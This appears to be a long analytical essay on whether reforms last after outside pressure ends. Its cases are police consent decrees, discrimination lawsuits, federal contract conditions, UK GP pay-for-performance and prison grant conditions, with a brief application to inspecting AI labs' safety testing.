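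A national trend is weak support for that explanation, because changes in where families live can also segregate schools. Research on individual court orders is more useful. Miller and Segal cite a study by Byron Lutz that linked the dismissal of desegregation orders to more segregation and higher Black drop-out rates. Miller and Segal themselves found that Black representation in local police departments weakened after school orders ended, especially in the higher ranks. They suspect that local politics had changed in ways that affected both schools and police departments. If so, that change may account for some of the decline after a judge's departure.

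Arizona's juvenile prison agency is one clear example of decline. It was under federal control from 2004 to 2007, and a later study that Chanin cites found that standards had slipped in suicide prevention and inmate education, both central to the original reforms.

But court orders can also change a whole profession. Walker cites Feeley and Rubin, who studied decades of American prison litigation. They argued that its effects lasted even after new limits on prisoners' lawsuits, because it had established constitutional standards and helped create a new generation of professional administrators. An individual prison could still neglect its duties, but its managers would be working in a profession that expected more of them than it had before the litigation.

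### Why some reforms lasted longer

Leadership matters while a decree is in force and probably afterwards. Reform of the New Jersey State Police stalled for several years, reportedly because the superintendent wasn't committed to it, and resumed once the state replaced him. In Los Angeles the monitor saw officers deliberately undermining the decree, while commanders encouraged residents to be outraged by its cost. The city then hired a new chief, William Bratton, who supported the reforms and led the department towards compliance.

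But Washington's experience suggests that reforms can erode even under a chief who supports them. Cathy Lanier ran the city's police both when oversight ended and when Bromwich's team returned in 2015, and she had described the reforms as part of the department's daily operations. Yet the department weakened its reporting rules while she was in charge. Such erosion may happen because managers see each small change as a sensible way to save time.

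Local allies can make it harder for leaders to abandon a reform. Cincinnati's agreement gave community groups and the police union a part in carrying it out. Pittsburgh's police union opposed the decree there and had no part in negotiating it, and residents had little formal role. Seattle's decree went further than Cincinnati's agreement by creating a Community Police Commission with a voice in police policy, and the city council later made the commission a permanent city agency. A local law can outlast a federal order, but it still depends on local politicians. Even in Cincinnati, where the agreement had much wider support than Pittsburgh's decree, leaders were eventually able to abandon it.

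Court oversight also ended more gradually in Los Angeles. Under a 2009 transition agreement, the federal court kept its authority over the case and could require further oversight until the police had dealt with the remaining problems. Chanin thinks that a department takes an abrupt ending as a sign that it no longer needs to pay attention to reform, and he recommends periodic outside checks.

This makes sense if a small chance of renewed oversight is enough to deter managers from dropping a practice. But the evidence from Los Angeles doesn't test the idea well, because the improvements there came before the gradual exit could have had much effect. The share of residents who rated the police good or excellent rose from just over 70% in 2007 to more than 80% in 2009, and the city's spending on civil rights settlements fell from $13.1 million in 2002 to $3.3 million in 2006.

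The nature of the reform may matter as much as how oversight ends. A hiring plan changes who works in a department, and most of those people stay for years. Suppose that 20% of a department's officers are Black when its plan ends, and that only 10% of its new recruits are Black from then on. If the department stays the same size and 3.6% of officers of every race leave each year, the Black share after fifteen years will be

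10 + 10 × 0.964¹⁵ = 15.8%

so more than half of the difference between the old workforce and the new recruits will remain. Supervisors who have to investigate every use of force can change their behaviour much faster. They could stop doing it properly the week after the monitor leaves.

A database or a written policy falls between the two. Pittsburgh's early-warning system could keep producing lists of officers indefinitely, but it would prevent little misconduct unless commanders acted on them. I therefore expect court-ordered changes in staffing to last longer than changes in supervision, even with equally committed leaders. The studies are consistent with this, but they examined different reforms in different places and did not compare these changes directly.

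### Costs and benefits of the decrees

Critics of police decrees object to their cost, length and federal interference in local government. By November 2017, Seattle had spent $32.5 million on its decree. In 2015, the monitor cost $1.1 million and the police department spent $6.6 million on compliance. If a decree runs longer than planned, the city has to keep paying until the judge is satisfied.

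Some of that money pays for things a well-run department would need anyway. In Los Angeles, police spending per resident rose from $314 in 2001, before the decree took effect, to $374 in 2008, then fell to $317 in 2011. Much of the initial increase went on equipment and administrative systems that the department had neglected. Walker notes that nobody has systematically compared the full costs of decrees with their benefits, which include fewer payouts in damages suits.

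Another criticism is that decrees reward paperwork. Because monitors mostly assess procedures, managers have a reason to concentrate on what the monitor will count. But monitors can also discover when a procedure exists only in name. In Albuquerque, the board meant to review uses of force did not meet for nearly two years while the decree was in effect. Investigations of officers also ran past the deadline in the union contract, and the department had to drop the cases. The monitor exposed both failures in public reports. After oversight ends, people outside the department are less likely to notice such failures.

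Decrees also leave some obstacles to reform in place. Many police contracts let officers appeal against discipline to an arbitrator. Walker cites a national survey of 333 appeals by dismissed officers, in which arbitrators ordered departments to rehire 46% of the officers. A chief who wants to maintain higher standards after a decree ends may therefore be unable to enforce them.

Police in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh do not seem to have done less work under decrees, although officers often say that decrees make them afraid to do their jobs. Some Los Angeles officers claimed that they now looked the other way when they saw a crime, but according to the department's figures, stops of pedestrians and drivers rose by 39% between 2002 and 2008. Arrests also increased, and more of them led to felony charges. Pittsburgh's officers made similar complaints, but researchers found no statistical evidence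 that they had reduced their efforts.

Defenders of decrees reasonably argue that earlier, piecemeal reforms did worse. A new policy on force achieves little if supervisors ignore it or if nobody reviews their supervision, and a decree can change policy, supervision and review at once. The available studies mostly find improvements during oversight, and Walker knows of none that found a decree a complete failure. The case for permanent improvement is weaker. If reforms need occasional outside checks to survive, cities should include the cost of those checks when deciding whether a decree is worthwhile.

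### When the federal government withdraws

A change of president can remove much of the federal pressure before a department has finished its reforms. In 2018 the Trump administration sharply limited the authority of local US Attorneys in existing decrees. It could not end those decrees, because only a judge can do that. A settlement that no judge has approved is much more vulnerable to such a change.

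In May 2025, the Justice Department moved to abandon its settlements with Minneapolis and Louisville. Both cities had signed in the last weeks of the Biden administration, but no judge had approved either settlement. Minneapolis was already bound by a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights agency, enforceable in state court. Louisville's mayor promised to continue with a local reform plan and an independent monitor. Neither case shows whether reforms can outlast a court, because a state court still had authority over Minneapolis and no court had begun to oversee Louisville's settlement.

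## Do lawsuits change how an organisation works?

Lawsuits have changed how some large employers work, but they don't do so reliably. Often the people who could fix a problem neither pay for the lawsuit nor learn what it uncovered. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, found that government inspections in the 1970s had stronger and longer-lasting effects on employers than lawsuits did. Inspections that began in the 1980s, when the government had lost interest in enforcement, had much weaker effects.

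### Who pays and who finds out

Damages are supposed to change an organisation by making someone in it pay for the harm, which leads managers to find out what caused it and change the practice responsible to avoid paying again. This works only if the people who can change the practice also feel the cost and know the cause.

Lawsuits often don't change how American police departments work. In most departments, according to *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012), the city attorney defends the case, the city pays from its own funds, and the police department keeps no record of which officers the plaintiff named, what evidence the lawyers gathered or how much the city paid. The Supreme Court, by contrast, has long assumed that officers pay settlements and judgments themselves, according to *Police Indemnification* (Schwartz, 2014).

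Suppose a city pays $2 million a year to settle lawsuits over police use of force. Better supervision would halve that and cost $600,000 a year, so the city would save $400,000. But if the supervision comes out of the police budget and settlements come out of a central fund, the police department loses $600,000 and saves nothing. A chief who considers only the department's budget will not improve supervision.

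Insurance can have the same effect, since a city whose insurer pays every claim for a fixed premium has much less reason to prevent the next one. But an insurer can also raise the premium or refuse cover until the city changes its practices. Schwartz has suggested that insurance contracts could help produce reform, according to a review of her article *How Governments Pay* in the online journal Jotwell. Rappaport (2016) describes cases in which insurers appear to regulate police conduct successfully.

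Charging the department for its lawsuits would still achieve little if nobody there knew what they were about. Schwartz told WKMS (2023), a public radio station, that when she worked as a lawyer on a large class action against New York's corrections department, the officers she interviewed had no idea how many times people had sued them. After that case, she found in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010) that senior officials also rarely have much useful information about misconduct suits, and that some departments systematically ignore that information.

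Private companies can fail to learn for other reasons. Kalev and Dobbin cite a study by Wooten and James of employers that faced discrimination suits, many of them repeatedly. Executives often defended their existing procedures, treated the complaint as an isolated case, and focused on defeating the lawsuit.

### Departments that study their lawsuits

In 2006, police officers in Portland, Oregon, chased James Chasse, a man with schizophrenia, and forced him to the ground. He died two hours later of chest injuries, and his family sued. Schwartz writes that almost every American police department would investigate such a death, but that in most of them the lawsuit would play little part.

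She found five that did pay close attention to lawsuits: the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department and the police in Portland, Seattle, Denver and Chicago. They investigated the allegations in new suits and looked for patterns across them. They also used evidence from trials and from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. When a case closed, they could compare the lawyers' file with their own investigation and see what their investigators had missed.

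Departments learned from some of these suits about alleged misconduct that nobody had reported through the complaints system. Even when a department already knew about an incident, discovery and trial often produced fuller evidence than it had. A department can learn from a case even if it settles cheaply or wins. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, extends the argument to organisations in general.

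Lawsuits are a poor source of information in other ways. Most people who suffer harm never sue, cases take years, and plaintiffs win or lose for reasons that may have little to do with what happened. Patient-safety researchers also argue that doctors who fear a lawsuit are less willing to report their mistakes. Schwartz accepts that litigation can discourage openness and recommends reading lawsuit data alongside other records, with independent auditors to help interpret it.

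Schwartz's study shows that police departments can learn from lawsuits. It doesn't show that the departments she studied behaved better than others, nor does she claim they did, and she notes that all five continued to have serious incidents. In January 2011 the Justice Department began a preliminary review of the Seattle police, who later came under a federal consent decree.

Lawsuits may also influence organisations that nobody has sued. In *Making Rights Real* (2009), a study of police misconduct, sexual harassment and playground safety, Charles Epp argues that activists used lawsuits to make officials worry about liability, and that reform-minded professionals used this worry to win support for written rules, training and internal oversight. On this account, a police chief might adopt a new policy on force because professional colleagues recommend it and the city's lawyers are nervous,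 even if the city has never lost a case. Personnel specialists spread equal employment offices among American companies in a similar way. As with those offices, the spread of rules and training doesn't show that anyone's conduct improved.

### Lawsuits and inspections compared

Kalev and Dobbin's study allows a direct comparison between lawsuits and compliance reviews. They surveyed managers at 814 workplaces about each workplace's history of both, and matched the answers to the annual staffing reports that employers send to the government. The data cover 1971 to 2002. About two-thirds of the workplaces had faced a discrimination suit under the Civil Rights Act, and about a third had gone through a compliance review.

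An office in the Labor Department reviewed how companies with federal contracts recruited, hired and promoted people. Officials could seek back pay for workers and, in rare cases, bar a company from federal contracts.

The Reagan administration made these reviews more frequent but less demanding and halved the office's staff. The government barred 13 contractors in fiscal years 1977 to 1980 and four from 1981 to 1985. The number of people receiving back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986.

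Kalev and Dobbin measured how the share of managers who were white women, Black women or Black men changed after an employer's first review or lawsuit. They expressed the result as a change in odds:

*odds = group's share of managers ÷ everyone else's share*

If white women hold 15% of management jobs, their odds are 15 ÷ 85, or 0.176. A first review in the 1970s raised the odds by an average of 34%, which would bring them to 0.237, or a share of about 19%. A first review in the 1980s would have raised the share to only about 16%. For comparison, white women's average share in the sample rose from 15% to 26% over the whole period.

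The effects of the early reviews also lasted. The table gives the estimated change in odds during each period, and a dash means the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The periods follow changes of administration, so "1980s" means 1981 to 1992.

| First event | Effect measured in | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review in the 1970s | 1970s | +29% | – | +25% |
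| | 1980s | +33% | +19% | +26% |
| | 1990s | +37% | +30% | +24% |
| Review in the 1980s | 1980s | +13% | – | +6% |
| | 1990s | – | – | – |
| Review in the 1990s | 1990s | – | – | – |
| Lawsuit in the 1970s | All three periods | – | – | – |
| Lawsuit in the 1980s | 1980s | +14% | – | – |
| | 1990s | +6% | −7% | −11% |
| Lawsuit in the 1990s | 1990s | – | – | −5% |

Lawsuits look worse here than they were overall, because Kalev and Dobbin estimated the effect of the number of lawsuits separately. Each suit, including the first, raised the odds for all three groups by about 2%. For Black men in the 1990s, at an employer whose first suit came in the 1980s, the total effect on the logarithm of the odds was

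−0.122 + 0.025 × number of suits

so it took five suits to outweigh the initial loss. Among workplaces that had faced any suits, the median number was six.

Kalev and Dobbin conclude that lawsuits had weaker but steadier effects than reviews. Their evidence that lawsuits did not lose effectiveness over time is weaker than their evidence that reviews did. The benefits for Black managers came from repeated suits, and the researchers assumed that each of these had the same effect whenever it happened. Managers could rarely remember the dates of later suits, so the researchers spaced them evenly between the first suit and the survey.

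### Why the early reviews lasted

Kalev and Dobbin think the effects of the early reviews lasted because inspectors got companies to change their hiring and promotion routines, whereas a lawsuit's deterrent effect fades unless someone sues again.

The researchers didn't observe these changes in routine directly, but there is some evidence that the companies were still hiring or promoting differently after the 1970s. Over the next two decades, the estimated advantage for women grew, even though their numbers in management were also rising elsewhere. That would not have happened if women and Black men had only kept the management jobs they gained in the 1970s, much as Black police officers stayed in their departments after court-ordered hiring plans ended.

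Stronger penalties may also help explain the difference between early and late reviews. Timing may matter too, because inspectors in the 1970s could still find obvious problems that many employers had fixed by 1985. Only about 830 of the study's 18,474 yearly observations came after a first review in the 1970s, so the early group was probably just a few dozen workplaces.

However, earlier research supports the main finding. Kalev and Dobbin cite Jonathan Leonard, who found that reviews between 1974 and 1980 increased Black men's employment by 7.9% and Black women's by 6.1%. He also found that federal contractors' advantage in hiring Black workers disappeared in the early and mid-1980s, when enforcement weakened.

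The decline matters because a government can quickly weaken inspections without repealing any law, by cutting staff or telling inspectors to be less demanding, but it can't replace judges as quickly. A safety mandate that relies on inspectors may therefore work well under one administration and poorly under the next. It is somewhat reassuring that the effects of the early reviews survived the Reagan years, but the effects were much smaller at companies first reviewed during those years.

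Politics also affects the courts. Dobbin and Kalev (2021), in *The Civil Rights Revolution at Work*, point out that Donald Trump appointed 54 federal appeals court judges in his first four-year term, almost as many as Barack Obama did in eight years. A change in the judiciary takes longer to affect employers, but also longer to reverse.

Lawsuits also depend on people being willing and able to sue. Dobbin and Kalev cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of full-time Black workers who say they have experienced discrimination at work file a formal charge, and that fewer than 3% of those who file get even a nominally favourable result. If so, fewer than three in 10,000 get such a result by filing a charge. Many workers fear retaliation or can't afford a lawyer, and a growing number have signed contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. An inspector can examine a company even if no employee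 is willing to complain.

### After the settlement

Some gains from lawsuits shrink once the case is over. Sheryl Skaggs studied American supermarkets from 1983 to 1998, and Kalev and Dobbin summarise her results. After a discrimination suit, supermarkets in federal court districts with more progressive judges moved more women and Latinos into management, though not more African Americans. Suits had little effect in other districts. Women's share of management in the sued supermarkets fell after a settlement or award.

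Kalev and Dobbin suggest that managers may have been retaliating. The managers may instead have promoted women mainly to improve their position in the case, and stopped when it ended. Deterrence would produce the same pattern, because the threat is greatest while the outcome is uncertain.

A settlement that requires new practices might prevent such a reversal. Dobbin and Kalev cite research by Elizabeth Hirsh and Youngjoo Cha on high-profile discrimination cases, which found that workforce diversity rose after settlements that required new personnel practices, attracted national news coverage or caused a sharp fall in the company's share price. Diversity typically fell after settlements with large financial penalties, which fits poorly with the theory that damages change conduct by making it expensive.

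The required practices also have to work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints, negotiates settlements in the cases it joins. According to Dobbin and Kalev, 88% of these settlements required the employer to post an equal opportunity policy and 87% required training, and neither measure does much to increase diversity. Mentoring programmes and recruitment at historically Black colleges have better records, but few employers have adopted them.

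### Large firms and small ones

Lawsuits affect big and small companies very differently, which the average effect does not show. Knight, Dobbin and Kalev (2022), in *Under the Radar*, examined 632 firms that the EEOC sued between 1997 and 2006. In every case the plaintiffs won something, usually through a consent decree. The researchers divided the firms into four equal groups by size and followed their staffing from 1987 to 2012.

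Black, Hispanic and Asian American men and women made consistent gains in management only in the largest quarter of firms, those with more than about 18,000 employees. The two middle groups showed no clear change. In the smallest quarter, firms with roughly 700 employees or fewer, white men's share of management rose after the firm lost its lawsuit, while the shares of Black men, Hispanic women and Asian American women fell.

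Even in the largest firms, most of the change happened at headquarters. Black women's share of managers there rose from 1.8% to 3.1%, and Hispanic men's from 1.3% to 2.4%. In the same firms' other offices, Black women's share rose from 3.0% to 3.2%.

Knight and colleagues attribute this to visibility. Managers tend to resent a successful lawsuit as an attack on their authority, and in a small firm they can act on that resentment without much risk. Investors, journalists and campaigners watch the largest firms, so executives at those firms have more reason to show that they have changed, especially at headquarters, where outsiders are most likely to look.

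The terms of the settlements give this explanation some support. At the headquarters of the largest firms, diversity rose by similar amounts whether or not the settlement required payments or policy changes. In other offices, people of color gained only when the settlement required at least one of these. That suggests publicity can be enough where outsiders are watching, while less visible parts of a company need specific obligations. But only 48 of the 172 cases involving the largest firms had neither requirement, so the comparison is uncertain. Size is also an imperfect measure of visibility, because large firms have bigger personnel departments and more jobs to fill.

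### Who ends up in court

People don't choose whom to sue at random, and this can distort the estimates in either direction. If workers tend to sue after an unusually bad year, regression to the mean will account for some of the later improvement. If a new chief executive hires many more women and some of them later sue, the lawsuit will appear to have caused a change that was already under way.

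Kalev and Dobbin compared each workplace with its own past, allowed for national trends, and found no sign that management had begun to change two or three years before the first suit. These checks don't fully separate the effect of repeated suits from changes already under way. A large company that is steadily becoming more diverse may also attract more lawsuits each year, and the model's estimate of the lawsuits' effect could then include that trend.

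Knight and colleagues' results apply to an even more highly selected group. Only about 0.2% of charges filed with the EEOC lead to a lawsuit, and the agency prefers strong cases that could have broad effects. The study therefore measures the effect on a firm of losing to a federal agency, which may be quite different from the effect of being sued by one worker with a private lawyer.

Comparing sued firms with others can also make lawsuits look less effective than they are. In Skaggs's study, competitors of the sued supermarkets also moved more women into management. Suppose a sued company raises women's share of management by 3 percentage points and its worried rivals respond by raising theirs by 2. A researcher who compares them will find an effect of 1 point, although the lawsuit caused both increases.

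The employment studies all measure hiring and promotion, not safety. Large employers have to report their staffing every year, so executives and researchers can easily see whether it has changed. An AI lab's safety work is harder to count, and the lab has to repeat it for every new model. A damages claim also normally requires someone who has suffered harm. If a lab skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, nobody may be able to sue, but an inspector could still find that the test was missing.

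## Do practices last when they are a condition of funding or contracts?

Some practices last after the funding or contract ends. American companies that lost their federal contracts went on increasing the Black share of their workforce, although only the contracts had required them to try. But when the National Health Service (NHS) in England stopped paying family doctors for certain checks and advice, the doctors recorded much less of both within a year. Whether a practice lasts seems to depend largely on what the money had paid for.

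### How a funding condition works

A condition on funding or a contract needs someone to declare that the organisation meets it, someone to check, and a funder willing to withhold money. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson issued in 1965, required federal contractors to make active efforts to prevent discrimination in hiring. According to Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), a company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each workplace and update it every year. The plan identified jobs in which the company employed fewer minority workers than expected given the qualified local workforce, and set goals and a timetable for correcting this.

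Officials seldom checked whether contractors complied. In 2004, an unusually busy year, they reviewed about 1% of the workplaces covered. The government almost never withdrew the money. More than 500,000 companies held federal contracts between 1972 and 2001, and by 2001 the government had barred 43 from further business, about 60% of which it later reinstated.

Conditions on funding or contracts are useful for studying whether practices last because organisations come under them and leave them at known dates. A contractor leaves when its contract ends, whether or not its hiring has improved. Thousands of companies also become contractors and stop at different times, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the condition from national trends. Police consent decrees are harder to study in this way because a department usually leaves one after two good years, so its figures may worsen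 afterwards by chance.

### Contractors before, during and after

Miller used large employers' annual staffing reports from 1978 to 2004. His main sample was 36,030 workplaces that had no federal contract when they first appeared in the data, later gained one, and then lost it without gaining another by 2004. He compared them with 161,703 workplaces that never had a contract.

His method is called an event study. He first lined up the workplaces by the year of their first contract, so that year 0 might be 1983 for one and 1996 for another. He then estimated how far each workplace's Black share of employees had moved from its level in the year before the contract, after allowing for other influences:

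*Black share = workplace's usual level + regional trend that year + effect of workplace size + θⱼ + error*

Here *j* is the number of years since the first contract, and θⱼ is the change that remains to be explained. Miller set θ to zero for the year before the contract. He found that θ was flat before year 0 and rose afterwards. If future contractors had already been hiring more Black workers, θ would have risen before year 0, and he could not have attributed the later increase to the contract. He then repeated the analysis, counting years from the loss of the last contract instead.

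| Period | Estimated yearly change in Black share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Before the first contract | −0.01 |
| After the first contract | +0.18 |
| Before the last contract ended | +0.32 |
| After the last contract ended | +0.17 |

Five years after a first contract, the Black share of staff had risen by an average of 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points. It rose by about 0.8 points more in the five years after the last contract ended. These changes are small for one employer, since 0.8 points is between one and two people at the sample's average workplace of 170 staff. But Miller calculates that an increase of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole American workforce would have eliminated the gap in joblessness between Black and white people in those years.

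Miller describes growth after regulation ended as similar in pace to growth after a first contract, and the table supports this. But growth was almost twice as fast in the years just before the last contract ended, so losing the contract seems to have slowed it. The two "during" figures probably differ because many first contracts were short. Only about 35% of the workplaces were still contractors a year after their first contract began, so the figure of 0.18 includes many years without a contract. In a smaller group of 2,530 workplaces that Miller could follow continuously for five years before and after the loss, growth did not slow, though that estimate is imprecise.

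The companies' workplaces did better than the police departments whose court-ordered hiring plans ended. Those departments kept their gains but stopped adding to them. The companies must still have been recruiting or keeping Black workers at a higher rate than before their first contract.

### Were the companies waiting for another contract?

A former contractor that expects to win another contract has a reason to keep hiring Black workers, so the pressure may not have ended. Miller tested this in several ways. Before winning their first contract, employers had no larger a Black share of workers than employers that never won one, so companies were apparently not hiring Black workers to improve their chances. The Black share at former contractors also kept rising even as they became much less likely to return. About 25% of firms that had gone one year without a contract held one the next year,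 compared with about 8% of firms that had gone four years without one.

Miller also compared workplaces that later regained a contract with those that did not. If employers had continued because they expected to win another contract, the workplaces that regained one should have made larger gains while waiting. The two groups' gains were nearly the same, which is good evidence against this explanation, although the comparison assumes that employers had some idea of their chances.

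Workplaces tended to shrink after losing a contract, and the Black share of employees could have risen because white employees left faster. But Miller found much the same pattern in the 43% of workplaces that grew. The pattern also appeared within occupations, so a change in the mix of jobs doesn't explain it.

Earlier researchers reached a different conclusion. Fidan Kurtulus (2016), whose study Miller discusses, used the same kind of data and found that a contract raised the Black share by less than 0.1 percentage points and that this initial effect vanished within about four years. Miller argues that such studies hide any lasting effect because they compare current contractors with a group that includes former contractors. If a contract permanently raises the Black share by 1 point, and half of today's non-contractors used to have one, the non-contractors' average will be 0.5 points higher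 and the comparison will find an effect of only 0.5 points.

This may also explain why Jonathan Leonard found that contractors' advantage disappeared when enforcement weakened in the 1980s. Miller found gains even then, but they were greater at workplaces belonging to larger firms, which inspectors had historically been more likely to visit. The threat of inspection may therefore have helped start the change, even if it wasn't needed to continue it.

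### Better ways of finding staff

Miller's explanation is that the condition led employers to invest in screening capital, his term for anything that helps them find and judge applicants. A company might hire a personnel specialist, develop a job test or get to know teachers at a school where it had never recruited. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Can temporary affirmative action policies have lasting effects?* (2017), he gave the example of finding out which administrators to speak to about a career fair.

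His mathematical model shows why a change in hiring could outlast the contract. In the model, an employer can only roughly judge how productive each applicant would be, and its judgements are less accurate for Black applicants, perhaps because it has always relied on referrals from white staff. Better screening helps most where those judgements are least accurate, so an employer that has to hire Black applicants at the same rate as others gains more from improving its screening than one that can simply hire fewer of them. When the contract ends, the employer has already paid for the better screening and has little reason to drop it.

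The evidence that contractors improved their screening and kept the improvements is indirect, and much weaker than the evidence for the lasting effect. Miller cites a survey in which regulated employers used more screening methods than similar unregulated ones. He also found that the Black share of a workplace's employees tended to rise as the workplace grew, and larger employers are known to screen more thoroughly. In businesses where a Black manager did the hiring, the Black share was lower in larger workplaces, as the model predicts if those managers were initially better at judging Black applicants.

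Miller accepts that he can't rule out other explanations for the results. New Black employees may have recommended friends, or managers may have abandoned a prejudice after working with the new employees. Either change would also last, but only screening capital is a method that the employer deliberately built.

### British doctors after the payments stopped

In April 2004 the NHS began paying general practices, which are mostly small businesses owned by doctors, for meeting more than 150 measures of quality. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, originally provided 20% to 25% of their income. A typical measure, or indicator, was the percentage of patients with an underactive thyroid who had had a blood test to check it.

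The NHS removed the payments for many indicators in 2014. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 of these indicators with six that still carried payments, using the records of 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded performance fell on all 12 in the first year but changed little on the other six, so a general decline in care is unlikely to be the cause.

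Recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, far more than thyroid testing (12.1) or cholesterol control in patients with heart disease (10.7). Doctors have to type in that they gave advice, whereas laboratory results enter the record automatically, so much of the fall in advice could come from doctors recording it less often rather than giving it less often. According to the list of indicators in Pulse Today, a magazine for doctors, practices could still earn money for recording advice to smokers with chronic conditions, and that indicator was among the six that changed little.

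Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall was in recording rather than in care. If doctors had cut back on lifestyle advice by the same 12 points as thyroid tests, the remaining 50 points would be advice they gave but didn't record. But advice takes time in a short appointment, so it may have been easier to drop than a test. The laboratory figures, some of which fell sharply, are better evidence that care itself changed. The Jersey Evening Post reported that, three years after the payments ended, one blood sugar test for patients with serious mental illness was down by 37.5%, compared with 9.2% for thyroid testing.

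The figures for cholesterol control need more caution, because the scheme counted a patient with no recorded result as a failure. Suppose a practice tests 80 of its 100 heart patients and 90% of those tested have their cholesterol under control, so it scores 72%. If it then tests only 70 and the same proportion pass, it scores 63%, although nobody's cholesterol has changed. Testing fewer patients is still worse care, but it does less immediate harm than a real 9-point fall in cholesterol control would.

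Scotland ended the whole scheme in 2016. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found only small reductions in the indicators that depended least on how doctors kept records.

### Did the payments improve care in the first place?

We can test whether a gain lasts after payments stop only if there was a gain to begin with. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. They estimated how far recorded quality differed from its previous trend after payments began, and again after payments stopped. The table gives the median difference for each type of indicator three years after each change, in percentage points.

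| Type of indicator | Example | After payments began | After payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple check | Measuring blood pressure | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex check | Screening diabetic patients' eyes | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate result | Controlling blood pressure | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatment | Giving flu vaccinations | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| All types | | +0.7 | −12.8 |

In the table, the losses after payments ended appear much larger than the gains after they began, partly because of the method. Quality was already rising before 2004 because of new guidelines and professional education, and the estimates assume that it would have kept rising at the same rate without payments. If the rise would have slowed, the payments achieved more than the table suggests. The two columns also cover different indicators. Across 14 groups of similar indicators, the median gain was 1.4 points and the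 median loss was 3.9.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may also have weakened doctors' own motivation. *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care* cites a little evidence for this from a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where health workers who had lost such payments were less motivated than those who had never received them. Such a loss of motivation would resemble the resentment that can follow a court order.

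One study in the review found that British doctors kept up simple checks after the payments for them ended. But doctors were still paid for the same checks under other indicators, so they still had a financial incentive to do them.

### American veterans' hospitals

Hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration had a better record. Benzer and colleagues (2014) studied their treatment of heart failure, pneumonia and acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. The hospitals improved while they were paid for performance and, according to the same literature review, sustained the improvements for up to three years after the payments stopped. The review suggests that they may have permanently adopted new standards of care.

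A second study of the veterans' system, by Hysong and colleagues, found that performance on outpatient measures stayed stable or improved after officials removed the incentives. However, officials kept measuring performance, and staff who know that someone will see their results may keep up a practice without being paid for it. The study is therefore weaker evidence that the practice could survive without any outside attention.

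More than one difference could explain the contrast with Britain. The veterans' hospitals belong to a single public organisation, while British practices are mostly separate small businesses. Treating heart attacks is also more central to a hospital's work than recording lifestyle advice is to a general practice's. Ho and colleagues point to two randomised trials, on blood pressure care in the United States and chlamydia screening in Australia, in which improvements faded once payments ended. The American trial took place in the veterans' system's own outpatient clinics, so gains did not always last even within that system.

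### A condition on prison grants

Under the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003, an American state loses 5% of certain Justice Department grants unless its governor certifies each year that every prison and other place of detention under the governor's control meets national standards for preventing sexual abuse. Outside auditors visit each facility once every three years. The governor has to consider their findings but can also use other information.

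The penalty is small. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the example of a state due to receive $3 million from the main grant affected. The calculation subtracts the $1.2 million that the state must pass on to local governments and adds back $250,000 set aside for very small local awards. The state loses 5% of the resulting $2.05 million, or $102,500. If meeting the standards cost more than that each year, the state would save money by refusing, though fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might still lead it to comply.

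For the first decade, most states could avoid even that loss by giving an assurance that they would spend the 5% on meeting the standards in future. The figures below include territories and the District of Columbia. They come from the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Annual Governors’ Prison Rape Elimination Act Certification and Assurance Submission* (2021) and its *FY 2025 List of Certification and Emergency Assurance Submissions*.

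| Fiscal year | Certified full compliance | Gave an assurance | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2 | 47 | 7 |
| 2017 | 19 | 34 | 3 |
| 2021 | 21 | 29 | 6 |
| 2025 | 26 | 22 | 8 |

Certification spread, though some of the early rise probably happened because audits had only begun in 2014. After more than ten years, fewer than half of the 56 jurisdictions certified compliance. In 2025, Alaska, Arkansas, Indiana, Utah and four territories neither certified nor gave an assurance. The other 22 gave assurances, but that option closed in October 2024, so they now have to certify or lose money.

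California was one of the 22. In August 2026 the Justice Department concluded that two of its women's prisons were failing to protect prisoners from sexual abuse by staff and had not adequately carried out the Act's requirements. *DOJ Finds Rights Violations at California Women's Prisons* (STL.News, 2026) reports that prisoners there made more than 375 allegations of sexual misconduct by staff between 2023 and June 2025. The finding came from a civil rights investigation that could lead to a lawsuit, which is a far more serious threat than a 5% cut.

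A certificate is also limited evidence of safety. Federal prisons undergo audits under the same Act. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that these audits mainly test technical compliance and are not designed to detect continuing abuse, according to Davis Vanguard's *GAO Report Confirms Persistent Sexual Abuse Crisis in Federal Prisons* (2026).

The funding condition is still in force, so we can't tell from it what prisons would do without it. But the funder, the Justice Department, has already relaxed parts of it. Davis Vanguard's *Federal Funding Cuts Jeopardize Prison Rape Prevention Efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the department cut funding that supported the national centre for training and audits. According to a lawsuit reported in The Advocate's *Lawsuit accuses Trump DOJ of stripping anti-rape protections from trans prisoners*, the department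 told auditors in December 2025 to stop checking the standards that protect transgender prisoners, without formally repealing them.

### What the money leaves behind

A condition is more likely to have a lasting effect if the funder's money goes towards something the organisation can keep using cheaply. Suppose a funder pays 50 for each of two practices over a five-year contract. The first costs 40 at the start, for a new method and the training to use it, plus 2 a year. The second costs 10 a year in staff time. If each practice is worth 6 a year to the organisation, it will keep the first when the contract ends and drop the second.

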